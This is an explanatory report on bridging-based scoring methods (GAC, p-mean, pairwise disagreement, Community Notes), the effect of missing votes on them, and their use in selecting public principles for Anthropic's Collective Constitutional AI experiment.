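A lower p gives more weight to the less supportive group. The formula is undefined at p = 0 and at minus infinity, so the table gives its limits there.

| p | What the score becomes | A | B |
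|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Share of all raters who agree | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 0 | Geometric mean, weighted by group size | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean, weighted by group size | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| Minus infinity | Lowest rate in any group | 0.20 | 0.66 |

B's score barely changes with p because its support is almost equal in the two groups. The highest-scoring statement changes at a p of about 0.5. Dividing the larger group into four similar parts would barely change these scores, since the parts share its weight. For a developer, the main attraction of the p-mean is that a single published number, p, shows how much extra weight the least supportive group receives, although the right value of p can't be determined mathematically.

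### Letting every statement divide the raters

All these scores still depend on dividing people into groups. Blair and colleagues use the divisions that the statements create, and average each statement's scores across all those divisions.

In the earlier example with six raters, raters 1 to 3 agreed with S1 and S2 and rejected S3, while raters 4 to 6 did the opposite. Everyone except rater 6 agreed with S4. Scoring S4 starts with dividing the raters by their votes on S1. All three who agreed with S1 also support S4, as do two of the three who rejected it, so the lower of the two support rates is 2/3. Dividing by S2 or S3 gives the same result. Dividing by S4 gives 0, because nobody who rejects S4 supports it. The score for S4 is the average of these four values, 0.50.

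Blair and colleagues also propose a score in the spirit of connectivity, which they call pairwise disagreement. On each division it equals

4 × (share of all raters who approve of both statements) × (share who approve of the scored statement but not the dividing one)

Its average over all divisions can be interpreted in terms of pairs of supporters. Each pair of people who support a statement contributes the fraction of all statements on which the two vote differently, and pairwise disagreement is proportional to the sum of these fractions. S4 has six pairs of supporters from opposite camps, and each pair differs on three of the four statements, so its total is 6 × 3/4 = 4.5. S3's supporters are raters 4, 5 and 6. Rater 6 differs from each of the other two only on S4, so the total is 2 × 1/4 = 0.5. S1 and S2 each have a total of 0 because the supporters of each statement vote alike on everything.

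| Statement | GAC, two groups | Pairwise disagreement | Average of lower rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| S3 | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| S1 and S2 | 0.16 | 0 | 0 |

S4 ranks first on all three scores. Each of the other statements has no supporters in one of the groups, so their GAC score of 0.16 comes entirely from smoothing.

Unlike GAC, pairwise disagreement also ignores how a statement's opponents are distributed across groups. A statement might have 30 supporters in each of two groups. If the groups have 70 and 30 members, all 40 opponents are in the larger group and GAC's product is 0.43. If each group has 50 members, there are 20 opponents in each and the product falls to 0.36. GAC therefore gives a higher score when all the opponents belong to the same group. Blair and colleagues point out that research on veto rights supports the opposite view, that a large, unified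 group of dissatisfied people deserves particular attention. They see no decisive answer, so they designed pairwise disagreement to give the same score, 0.36, in both cases.

They justify these scores with axioms, which are simple conditions that a good score ought to meet. Three of them lead to averaging over divisions:

- It does not matter which person cast which set of votes.
- Copying every rater the same number of times leaves the scores unchanged.
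- If two sets of statements are combined, a statement's new score is the average of its scores on the two sets, weighted by the number of statements in each.

Blair and colleagues prove that a score meets all three conditions exactly when it is an average over the divisions that the statements create. They then show that, apart from a constant multiplier, pairwise disagreement is the only way to score each division that meets three more conditions. The score must not depend on how the opponents are distributed, must rank statements as GAC does when the group sizes are fixed, and must fall to a quarter of its value when two groups with equal approval rates both have those rates halved. The p-mean likewise follows from a set of conditions that includes proportionality.

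The condition about combining sets of statements is the most open to dispute because it makes every statement count equally as a dividing line, so ten rewordings of the same complaint count ten times. Anyone who can submit statements could change the scores by submitting such rewordings. Blair and colleagues reply that contentious issues naturally attract more statements, and that moderators can remove irrelevant ones. They also suggest giving less weight to platitudes, with the help of human moderators or a language model. This would help with a list of principles, but someone would have to decide which disagreements matter.

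### The French election test

Blair and colleagues compared the scores using approval votes collected during the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007. The 2002 data cover 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, and the 2007 data cover 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. Both datasets include every voter's opinion of every candidate, so missing votes cannot explain any difference between the rankings.

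In 2002 the differences were reasonable. Pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval. GAC and the p-mean, which Blair and colleagues set to the minimum, both ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first, who had only 30% approval but more varied supporters. The 2007 results are much harder to defend. The table shows the p-mean's top five.

| Candidate in 2007 | Approval | Rank by p-mean | Rank by pairwise disagreement | Rank by GAC |
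|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayrou | 47% | 1 | 1 | 11 |
| Royal | 41% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Laguiller | 43% | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Besancenot | 22% | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Voynet | 16% | 5 | 5 | 4 |

François Bayrou was a centrist with the highest approval in the table and supporters from across the political range. GAC nevertheless ranked him 11th of 12, far below a candidate with a third of his support. Its winner had both a lower approval rate and less varied supporters. (The name "Laguiller" may be a mistake in the data, since Arlette Laguiller won little more than 1% of the actual vote that year, but the case against GAC does not depend on who the winner was.)

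Blair and colleagues blame the groups that the clustering produced. The votes on Bayrou plausibly helped create those groups, because approval of him was almost evenly split and PCA gives evenly split columns a lot of influence. If the people who rejected Bayrou formed their own group, that group's factor would be close to zero however varied his supporters were. The same could happen to a chatbot response that about half of the raters support. Averaging over many divisions reduces this problem, because a statement's own votes define only one of them.

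The scores depend on how raters are grouped. Using 371 statements from a real Polis conversation, Blair and colleagues reproduced Polis's published scores exactly when they used its published groups. When they clustered the same raters again, roughly one pair of statements in nine changed order, and one statement's score moved by 0.565. A different number of groups might account for some of these changes, since the score is a product across groups and shrinks as groups are added.

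Even so, the case against GAC is weaker than Bayrou's rank alone suggests. The three scores produced largely similar rankings on three smaller sets of complete votes, two from groups in a poster competition and one from a university's choice of tutorials, and they had the same winner in two of the sets. Pairwise disagreement also has an advantage on the measure of how varied a candidate's supporters are, because it is essentially that measure multiplied by the square of the approval rate. It can therefore never choose a candidate who has both less varied supporters and a lower approval rate than another candidate. The elections show that scoring candidates using a single division of the voters can badly misrepresent one with broad support, even with complete votes.

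### Community Notes: a score without groups

Community Notes uses a viewpoint scale instead of groups. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the model behind it, which predicts each rating as

r = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "not helpful" as 0, and "somewhat helpful", an option added later, as 0.5.

- μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
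- i_u is the leniency of rater u.
- f_u and f_n are the positions of the rater and the note on the viewpoint scale. Their product raises the prediction when both are on the same side of zero and lowers it when they are on opposite sides.
- i_n is the note intercept, the part of the note's ratings that viewpoint and leniency do not explain. This is the bridging score.

The algorithm chooses all these numbers together to bring its predictions as close as possible to the actual ratings while penalizing large values. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) gives the penalty coefficients as 0.15 for the rater and note intercepts and 0.03 for the viewpoint terms. These coefficients favor explaining a rating by viewpoint over explaining it by the quality of the note. Li, De and colleagues (2025) write in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*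 that the model explains as much as it can through viewpoints, so a note needs universal appeal to get a high intercept. In the core model, a note counts as helpful if its intercept is at least 0.40 and as unhelpful if it is −0.08 or lower.

The equation is not specific to notes and can also score responses A and B. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* describes the same model in terms of agree votes. Suppose the model has placed the 70 raters at +1 and the 30 at −1, all equally lenient, and ignore the penalties. A's ratings average 0.94 among the 70 and 0.20 among the 30. The model fits this gap by giving A a viewpoint of 0.37, so A's intercept and the constants μ and i_u sum to 0.57. B's viewpoint is almost zero, and the same sum for B is 0.66. B again scores higher, but by a much smaller margin than under GAC.

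In this simple case, the note intercept ranks responses by the average of the two groups' approval rates. This prevents the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, but it does not penalize uneven support as the product or the minimum does. If everyone in the larger group and 40% of the smaller group supported a response, its average would be 0.70 and it would rank above B. Its GAC would be 0.40, below B's 0.43.

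The result also depends on where zero lies on the viewpoint scale, because the intercept describes how a rater at zero would judge the note. The example put zero halfway between the camps. If the 70 raters were at +0.6 and the 30 at −1.4, zero would be the average rater's position. A would then get 0.72 and B 0.66, their shares of all the votes, and A would win. The penalties determine where the model places zero. The ratings alone can't, because the model can move zero and adjust the intercepts without changing any prediction. A developer who uses this model where one camp of raters dominates should therefore check where zero lies.

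Weyl and colleagues prefer the theoretical basis of Community Notes to that of GAC because Community Notes uses regression to estimate a note's quality after removing the effect of partisanship. The example makes that advantage look smaller, since GAC at least has a clear meaning as a share of pairs. A survey by Wojcik and colleagues provides better evidence for Community Notes, as people with different political affiliations found the notes chosen by the model more helpful than those chosen by a baseline without bridging.

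### How the live algorithm differs

The equation remains the core of Community Notes, but X has added other models and rules. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) lists further models for particular topics and groups, a "Gaussian" aggregation method, and filters based on raters' records and the tags they attach to notes. A note also needs a minimum balance of helpful ratings, and its viewpoint must lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The viewpoint rule partly makes up for the weakness described above, since it can stop a one-sided note with a high intercept.

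In November 2025, X announced a pilot of a new way to aggregate note scores after criticism that notes appeared too slowly, according to a submission published by the Oversight Board (2025), which reviews Meta's content decisions. Outsiders can follow such changes because X releases the notes and ratings daily and publishes the scoring code whenever it updates the live scorer.

Every model in the live system still places viewpoints on a single line. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, X uses one dimension to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns for real ones) and expects to add more as the data grow. They tested this choice by refitting the basic model with two dimensions on 212.9 million ratings from about 1.07 million raters. The first dimension matched left and right in politics. They interpret the second, which was largely independent of the first, as trust in institutions such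 as health agencies and established news outlets. Adding the second dimension improved predictions of unseen ratings, but adding a third helped little.

The share of notes that X publishes varies widely along the second dimension. Andreou and Sirivianos found that, among notes with at least 100 ratings that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those closest to neutral on the second dimension but only 11.7% of those furthest from it. A note that left-wing and right-wing raters both find helpful can therefore go unpublished because it divides people who trust institutions from people who don't.

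It is less clear that X should publish more of these notes. Some may be less helpful, and the two-dimensional model gives them the same low intercepts as the one-dimensional model. Only the two-dimensional model shows that raters at one end of the added dimension support the notes. Someone would still have to decide whether agreement between left and right is enough when people remain divided over whom to trust.

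## What missing votes do to the groups and the scores

The French voters gave an opinion on every candidate, but most cells in a Polis vote matrix are empty. In the Taiwanese consultation about Uber, people submitted 197 statements and voted on an average of 10.57 each, or about 5%, as Halpern, Kehne and colleagues (2022) note in *Representation with Incomplete Votes*. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* attributes such gaps to raters coming and going, new statements continuing to arrive, and the list soon becoming too long for anyone to finish. Having more participants does not fill these gaps. In a consultation on the platform Make, described in *Toward Collective-Centric Evaluation of Preference Inference for Participatory Democracy* (2026), some 54,000 people cast over 892,000 votes, about 17 each.

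The missing votes are not random either. Routing shows some statements far more often than others, and people who leave early never see what others write later. Some groups also vote more than others, which biases the tallies (*AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares*, 2024). In the scoring examples, 66 of the 70 raters in the larger group and six of the 30 in the smaller group support response A. If each member of the larger group has a 40% chance of voting on A and each member of the smaller group has a 10% chance, the larger group casts about 28 votes and the smaller group about three. About 87% of those votes are agrees, although only 72% of all raters support A. GAC avoids this bias by calculating each group's rate separately, but the smaller group's rate then depends on about three people.

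### What smoothing hides

If three people in a group vote on a response and all three agree, the smoothed rate is 4/5, or 0.80. If 80 out of 100 agree, it is 81/102, or 0.79. The second figure is far more reliable, but the score doesn't reflect this. Adding 1 to the number of agreements and 2 to the number of votes amounts to assuming, before anyone votes, that every agreement rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely. On that assumption, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 0.40 and 0.99 in the first case and between 0.71 and 0.87 in the second.

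Here are A and B again, with two responses that the smaller group has hardly seen.

| | Agrees, larger group | Agrees, smaller group | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.20 |
| B | 46 of 70 | 20 of 30 | 0.43 |
| C | 66 of 70 | No votes yet | 0.47 |
| D | 66 of 70 | 3 of 3 | 0.74 |

C outranks B because smoothing assigns the smaller group 50% support for a response none of its members has seen. D ranks first because of three votes, and it might be as unpopular in the smaller group as A. If six of a group's 30 members support a response and three random members vote, all three support it about 0.5% of the time. About 500 of 100,000 such responses would therefore score 0.74, and a developer who selects the highest-scoring responses would select those.

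Small samples can also reverse a ranking without such selection. If everyone in the larger group votes but only three random members of the smaller group vote on each response, A scores higher than B about one time in five.

### How many votes two raters share

To tell whether two raters vote alike, the software needs statements that both have voted on. Suppose there are m statements, the software shows them at random, and the observation rate is q. The chance that both raters voted on a given statement is q × q, so on average they share q² × m statements.

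A Polis conversation about Seattle's $15 minimum wage had 339 raters, 54 statements and an observation rate of 15.7%, so the average rater voted on 8.5 statements. A pair of raters had voted on about 1.3 of the same statements on average. Roughly a quarter of pairs had none in common and another third had exactly one, which is very little evidence of whether two people think alike.

Suppose there are 100,000 chatbot responses and each rater votes on one in a thousand. Each rater casts 100 votes, about 12 times as many as in Seattle, but two raters share only 0.1 responses on average, and nine in ten pairs share none.

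Uneven routing raises the average overlap between raters. If half of the Seattle statements had a vote rate of 25% and the other half 6.4%, two raters would share about 1.8 statements on average, nearly all of them from the half that the software showed more often.

Mean-filling then weakens the patterns that PCA detects. If votes are missing at random, the correlation between two columns is multiplied by the observation rate q. If each person votes the same way on two statements, their correlation is 1 in a full matrix but only 0.16 at Seattle's rate. A column's variance also shrinks in proportion to its observation rate, so a statement at 25% has about four times the influence on the map of an equally divisive one at 6.4%. Early seeds, which collect the most votes, therefore have extra influence on the groups even after routing has stopped.

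### Ordinary preference datasets

Preference datasets usually spread their raters over many prompts and responses, so few items have many judges. They may not record who made each choice, and they often force raters to choose between two responses. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) show that no analysis of such anonymous, forced choices can determine why a comparison split 50–50. The data would be the same whether the raters formed two camps with firm and opposite views, all wavered, or had no preference but had to pick one.

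Asking the same rater twice separates lasting disagreement from wavering. If raters split evenly into two firm camps, two different raters disagree half the time, but nobody disagrees with their own earlier answer. If everyone wavers, raters disagree with themselves as often as with each other. Letting raters abstain shows how many have no preference. Saravanan and colleagues tested these methods on synthetic data and found that only using both together reliably identified all three situations.

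Repeated questions still do not show who sides with whom. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, compare two populations ranking options a, b and c. In one, all six possible rankings are equally common. In the other, half the people rank them a, b, c and the other half c, b, a. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so pairwise totals cannot distinguish them. Asking people to pick their favorite of the three would reveal the difference, because nobody in the divided population would pick b. However, Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that for any set size, some populations differ only in their choices from larger sets.

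*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) shows that choices from an anonymous pool of people with differing preferences cannot determine even the average strength of preference. Adding response times makes the average recoverable under a particular model of how people decide, but it would not reconstruct opinion groups. A developer who wants a bridging score will usually have to collect new votes, with rater identities recorded and many raters voting on the same items.

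### The masking experiments

Blair and colleagues tested the effect of missing votes by deleting votes from the French election data. They treated each score's ranking on the complete data as correct, then checked how well the same score recovered it at observation rates from 5% to 95%, with 20 trials for each condition. They measured this with Kendall's tau, the share of candidate pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings get 1, unrelated ones about 0, and reversed ones −1.

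When votes were deleted at random, pairwise disagreement and the p-mean kept a high tau, but GAC deteriorated noticeably at voting rates below 50%. The gap between GAC and the other two widened when Polis's routing formula determined which votes to keep. GAC's tau fell below zero at low rates in both elections, meaning its rankings had more pairs in the wrong order than in the right one. The median voting rate in the public Polis data examined was 15.5%, well within the range where GAC did badly.

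They again blame GAC's reliance on a single clustering, but smoothing may contribute too. Most candidates had less than 50% approval, and routing shows unpopular candidates to fewer people. A candidate whose only vote in a group is a disapproval gets a smoothed rate of 0.33, higher than the 0.30 of a candidate with 30 approvals out of 100.

These results are a serious warning, but the French data are a harder test for GAC than a typical Polis conversation with the same observation rate. Blair and colleagues describe applying Polis's seven-vote minimum. With 12 candidates and a random 15.5% of votes observed, only two or three of the 2,836 voters in the 2007 data would meet it. In a conversation with 128 statements, the same rate gives about 20 votes per voter, so most voters would meet the minimum.

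The data also suit the rival scores, which need people who voted on both candidates in a pair. At 15.5%, each pair of candidates has about 68 such voters, compared with about eight raters for each pair of statements in Seattle. On three smaller datasets, with 60 to 82 voters, GAC came closer to the other scores but still did worse overall.

The test also measures only how stable a ranking is when votes are missing, so a score that ranked candidates alphabetically would get a perfect tau. With complete votes, GAC ranked the centrist Bayrou 11th in 2007, so the test treated any ranking from incomplete votes that moved him up as mistaken.

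When votes are actually missing, there is no complete ranking to check the scores against. In the Seattle conversation, each of the three scores ranked a different statement first. The top statement by pairwise disagreement called the wage rise a good if imperfect start on inequality (72% approval). The top statement by p-mean said that no business should pay less than a livable wage (63%), and the top statement by GAC predicted that customers would pay more and might go out less (59%). The p-mean's top statement had higher approval and more varied supporters than GAC's, which counts against GAC, but missing votes affect both of those measures too.

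### How many raters the newer scores need

Blair and colleagues estimate their own scores without filling in missing votes. For each division, they calculate approval only from raters who voted on both the scored statement and the dividing statement. They calculate the relative size of the two sides from all votes on the dividing statement, including those of people who never saw the scored statement.

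They prove that these estimates approach the true scores as the number of raters grows, provided a rater's chance of voting on a statement depends only on the statement. For pairwise disagreement, the number of raters that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the logarithm of the number of statements and with the inverse square of the permitted error. It also grows with the inverse cube of the lowest voting rate on any statement or the smallest share of raters on one side of any statement, whichever is lower.

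The guarantee is far too cautious to use for planning. With 54 statements, a lowest rate or share of 15.7%, a permitted error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, it requires about 1.6 billion raters. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers may be infeasible and offer the guarantee as a guide to which quantities matter.

The logarithm also understates how many raters a long list needs, because it applies only if the observation rate stays the same as the list grows. People barely vote more when the list is longer, so doubling the list roughly halves the rate. Because the required number of raters scales with the inverse cube of the rate, it rises by a factor of about eight.

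### Choosing questions as the votes come in

Halpern, Kehne and colleagues studied the related problem of choosing a few statements that represent everyone when each rater sees only some of them. They aim to give each group a fair share. If a developer chooses k statements, any set of raters that makes up at least 1/k of the total and agrees on some statement should include at least one person who approves of a chosen statement. In their model, each query shows a random rater at most t statements.

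Suppose a developer wants to choose two statements from three. Half the raters approve only of statement 1, and the other half approve of both 2 and 3. Each statement has 50% approval, but choosing 2 and 3 would leave half the raters without a statement they approve of. Only people who vote on at least two of the three can reveal this. With 1,000 statements there are about 500,000 pairs, so deciding in advance which statements each rater sees will probably miss the pairs that matter.

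For more complicated examples, Halpern and colleagues prove that, for some values of k, lists fixed in advance require a number of queries that grows at least as fast as the eleventh power of the number of statements. This holds even if every query returns the whole population's votes on its list.

Adaptive questions avoid this. The algorithm starts with any k statements and shows new raters those k and some others. It then estimates how much adding each of the other statements would raise the set's total score. A rater's first approved statement in the set counts as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on, which gives more weight to people with little representation. The algorithm adds the statement that would raise the score most, removes the one whose removal would lower the score least, and repeats until no addition would help much. For a fixed k, the number of raters it needs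 grows only slightly faster than the number of statements.

The numbers needed for a guarantee are again very large, but the method did better in tests on 13 Polis datasets. With 87 to 1,000 raters and 20 votes each, a refined version met a sufficient condition for fair representation in 83% of cases. Choosing the most approved statements failed that condition in 38% of cases, even with access to every vote. To run this test, the researchers had to predict the missing votes, and they removed statements with more than 60% approval. A bridging score is most likely to favour those statements, so the test provides little evidence of how well adaptive questions would find common ground.

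Lindeboom, Grossi and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Committees with Incomplete or Inaccurate Approval Ballots*, found a similar gap between fixed and adaptive questions for the simpler aim of giving as many people as possible at least one statement they approve of. The number of queries needed grows with the square of the number of statements when the questions are fixed, but only roughly linearly when they are adaptive.

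A training team could use the same idea by showing each new rater the statements whose scores are least certain in that rater's group. Polis already adapts its routing to earlier votes, but it steers voters towards statements that people like or that divide them. Adaptive routing lets early voters influence what later ones see, so a coordinated group that arrives first could keep a statement from being shown to later voters. Statements submitted late may also get too few votes, which Halpern and colleagues would address with a submission deadline.

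### A common core, intervals and scores without clusters

The simplest remedy is to show everyone the same core of statements and use only those to form the groups. In the example with 100,000 responses, each rater could cast 20 of their 100 votes on a common core. Two raters would then have just over 20 items in common on average, instead of 0.1. Because the median Polis rater casts only about 30 votes, a core for volunteers would have to be shorter, perhaps 10 or 15 statements. The team should draw the core from an earlier round of open voting and publish it, to limit arguments over which statements belong in it.

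Having every rater vote on a shared core fixes the groups, but it doesn't supply votes on the other responses. If 1,000 raters each cast their other 80 votes on the 100,000 responses, each response gets an average of 0.8 votes. Collecting 100 votes on every response would take ten million votes.

Intervals around the scores are easy to compute, and every team should report them. In the table above, using the low end of the 95% range for the smaller group would cut C's score to 0.02 and D's from 0.74 to 0.37, which is below B's 0.43. These ranges treat the groups as fixed. To include uncertainty about the groups, a team can repeatedly resample the raters with replacement and rerun the clustering and scoring each time. Intervals do not correct for votes that are missing because of what people think.

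Scores that need no clustering held up better in the masking experiments, and they look like the best choice for a few dozen principles. But they do not solve the problem of extreme sparsity. With 10,000 raters who each see one response in a thousand, the average pair of responses has only 0.01 raters who voted on both, so nearly all the divisions cannot be calculated.

The Community Notes model also needs no clusters. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, suspect that its fitting procedure produces a polarised spread of viewpoints even when the ratings are not polarised.

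### Predicting the missing votes

For a very large set of responses, the only option left is to predict votes. Revel and Pénigaud cite a reported accuracy of 75 to 80% for Remesh's predictions. In *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026), a language model's predictions of support matched participants' earlier votes 81% of the time on each of two policy recommendations.

Research on "digital twins", models that predict a person's new answers from their old ones, gives similar figures. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites an accuracy of about 0.72 for some 2,000 Americans, which is 88% of the rate at which people repeated their own answers. That rate was therefore about 82%, and no predictor should be expected to do much better. In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), selecting which earlier answers to use as evidence raised a small model's accuracy at predicting exact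 answers from 0.573 to 0.623 in one survey wave and from 0.558 to 0.626 in another.

A model can predict votes with high accuracy and still produce useless bridging scores. A model that predicted "agree" for everyone on response A would be right 72% of the time but wrong about 24 of the 30 people in the smaller group. If a model instead gives every rater the population's average chance of agreeing, 72% for A and 66% for B, the GAC before smoothing is 0.72² = 0.52 for A and 0.66² = 0.44 for B. The bridging score then ranks A above B, just as majority support does. A overtakes B once the predictions for each group move about two thirds of the way from that group's real rate to the population average.

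Models do tend to make this kind of error. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested predictions of personality scores and found that many models stayed close to population averages, so a low average error did not show that they could predict how individuals differ. In *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025), models predicted too many votes in favour and too few abstentions, and did worst for parties at the political extremes. These models were least accurate about the people who dissent, and a bridging score depends most on those people.

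Simulated discussion is another source of false agreement. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, gave AI agents real participants' starting answers. The agents reached full consensus 34 to 44 percentage points more often than the matched human groups. For a 2017 South Korean deliberation on nuclear reactors, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found that agents built from respondents' records did not reproduce the panel's opening opinions or its later changes.

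Some of these tests used small or old models, and current ones may do better. A developer can test this by hiding some real votes from every group, predicting them, and reporting the error for each group separately. Real votes can also correct the predictions. Suppose a model predicts 60% support across a whole group and 70% among the members who have voted. If only 50% of those members agreed, the prediction for them was 20 points too high, and subtracting that error from the group's 60% gives a corrected estimate of 40%. This works only if those members are a random sample of the group. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) studies how to distribute a limited human sample when a model predicts the other answers.

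Grossi objects, in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, that filling in missing votes attributes views to people who never expressed them. More accurate predictions would not answer this objection, which is strongest when a developer wants to claim that a group approved of something. Predicted votes seem acceptable for deciding which responses to show people next, but a published claim that every group supports a principle should be based on votes that members of each group cast.

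## Using the scores to choose written principles for training

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that promotes public participation in AI, asked about a thousand Americans to help pick rules for an AI chatbot. They collected votes on Polis, ranked the proposed rules by GAC and trained a language model on the highest-ranked ones. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) write in *Collective Constitutional AI* that, to their knowledge, this was the first language model fine-tuned on principles collected from the public. It was also the first time GAC shaped a trained model.

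### Who voted, and on what

A survey company recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography. The team could not balance the sample by race because the company's tools did not track it. Participants had to have recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and to have read news about it, because pilots without this filter drew a lot of nonsense. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, so the sample is closer to Americans who follow AI than to Americans in general.

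Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, and 275 statements remained after moderation. Both published accounts give an average of 34 votes per person, but these totals work out at 38. The observation rate was therefore at most 14%, in the range where GAC did badly in the masking experiments.

The team wrote 21 seed statements, and at least nine of them are in the finished constitution, either alone or merged with similar statements. Five of those nine, including the rule against endorsing torture, slavery or cruelty, had come from the constitution that Anthropic's staff wrote. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic's own account of the project, says the seeds were unlikely to have made a material difference because only the first few voters were especially likely to see them. That is hard to reconcile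 with how many seeds are in the finished constitution. None of the eight seeds that the team had tagged as potentially controversial survived in recognisable form, although one principle does mention conspiracy theories.

### From votes to 75 principles

Polis's standard clustering produced two opinion groups, the fewest it can return. GAC ranged from 0.04 to 0.96 across the statements, with a median of 0.70. The team selected statements from the highest GAC down, stopping at an effective threshold of 0.723. A statement reaches that score with about 85% agreement in each group, or with 100% in one and 72% in the other, so every selected statement had estimated support of at least 72% in both groups.

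The estimates were rough because the average statement had at most 139 votes, or about 70 from each group if the groups were equally large. For a statement with 85% agreement in both groups, sampling error alone then gives the GAC a 95% range of about 0.62 to 0.82. Since half the statements scored above 0.70, many must have been close to the cut-off, and some probably fell above or below it by chance.

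People also made a series of decisions between the votes and the finished principles that no formula settled for them.

- Which statements to allow. CIP moderated alone and removed about three quarters of the submissions. Most of its criteria were routine (duplicates, hateful or unintelligible text), but it also removed statements that it thought a constitution could not put into effect, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity.
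- Where to stop. The team counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, which has 58 principles, and took statements from the top of the ranking until these also contained 95 ideas. It wanted a document similar to one that already worked in training. If Anthropic had written a longer constitution, statements with less public support would have got in.
- What counts as one idea. Two people split the statements into ideas separately and then settled their differences.
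- Which statements to merge. Three people did this, again separately at first. They combined "AI should not encourage racism" with two similar statements into one principle about racism, sexism and discrimination. Nobody voted on the combined version, so it has no GAC of its own. Anthropic remained unsure about removing duplicates, because keeping them might have preserved majority opinion better.
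- How to reword them. Participants voted on rules for "the AI", but the training method needed instructions beginning "Choose the response that...". This turns an absolute rule into a comparison, and sometimes it changes more than that. "The AI should never provide misinformation" became an instruction to choose the response "least intended to provide misinformation", which brings in an intention that nobody had voted on.
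- How much each principle counts. All 75 counted equally, whether a statement had scored 0.73 or 0.96. Huang and colleagues mention the alternative of using GAC to weight the choice of principles during training.

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) left the public constitution out of the large collection of candidate principles they assembled in *C3AI* because researchers had modified it. They instead used the 20 raw statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement.

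Merging did not remove all the repetition either. At least six of the 75 principles still call for truthfulness or factual accuracy in slightly different words, which gives that theme extra weight. Any method that scores statements one at a time is prone to this, because two wordings of a popular idea both score well. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) reports the same problem with principles chosen by how well each one predicts people's choices between responses on its own. Choosing principles by how well they predicted those choices as a group gave a more varied list and raised accuracy on the training data from 66.8% to 70.5% in one version of the method and from 69.4% to 70.8% in another.

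Scoring one statement at a time can also leave a minority unrepresented. Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*, imagine 100 voters choosing ten of 27 candidates. Sixty voters approve of 17 candidates. The other 40 reject seven of those, are neutral about the other ten, and approve only of the ten remaining candidates, about whom the 60 are neutral. Ranking by approvals minus disapprovals fills all ten places with candidates whom only the 60 support.

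GAC would do no better. If the blocs are the opinion groups and voters pass on candidates they are neutral about, each of the larger bloc's 17 candidates scores 0.023 and each of the smaller bloc's ten scores 0.016. GAC counts a pass the same as a disagreement, so the seven candidates that the smaller bloc's 40 members reject score the same as the larger bloc's other ten, which those members don't mind. With a cut-off near 0.723, a developer would at least choose none of these candidates.

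### Two models that differed only in their constitutions

Anthropic then used Constitutional AI to train two models the size of Claude Instant, a small model it offered at the time. The "Public" model was trained with the 75 public principles and the "Standard" model with Anthropic's 58. Both had the same pretraining data, human feedback on helpfulness, prompts, settings, number of training steps and random seeds.

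Early models answered "hey" by apologising for their previous harmful responses because harmlessness data made up too much of the training mix, so the team had to give that data less weight. Anthropic also came to think that using the same prompts for both models was probably a mistake. A principle about people with disabilities can't affect training much if hardly any prompts touch on the subject, so the experiment may understate the effect the public constitution could have.

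| | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Elo score for helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Elo score for harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The constitution made no real difference to knowledge or mathematics. The Elo scores come from raters who talked to two models at once and chose the response they preferred, with 500 comparisons for each pair of models. The gap in helpfulness is well within the margin of error. The 22-point gap in harmlessness corresponds to raters preferring the Standard model about 53% of the time, and Huang and colleagues call it only just statistically significant.

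It is unclear which model that gap favours. Huang and colleagues discuss the result as harmlessness in their text, but they label the row in their table "Harmfulness", and they then conclude that people found the Standard model slightly more *helpful*. If the label in the table is right, the Public model was safer. Harmlessness is the more natural reading, since the scores come from raters choosing the better response, and it would mean the Standard model was slightly safer. Anthropic's earlier account reported no significant difference on either score.

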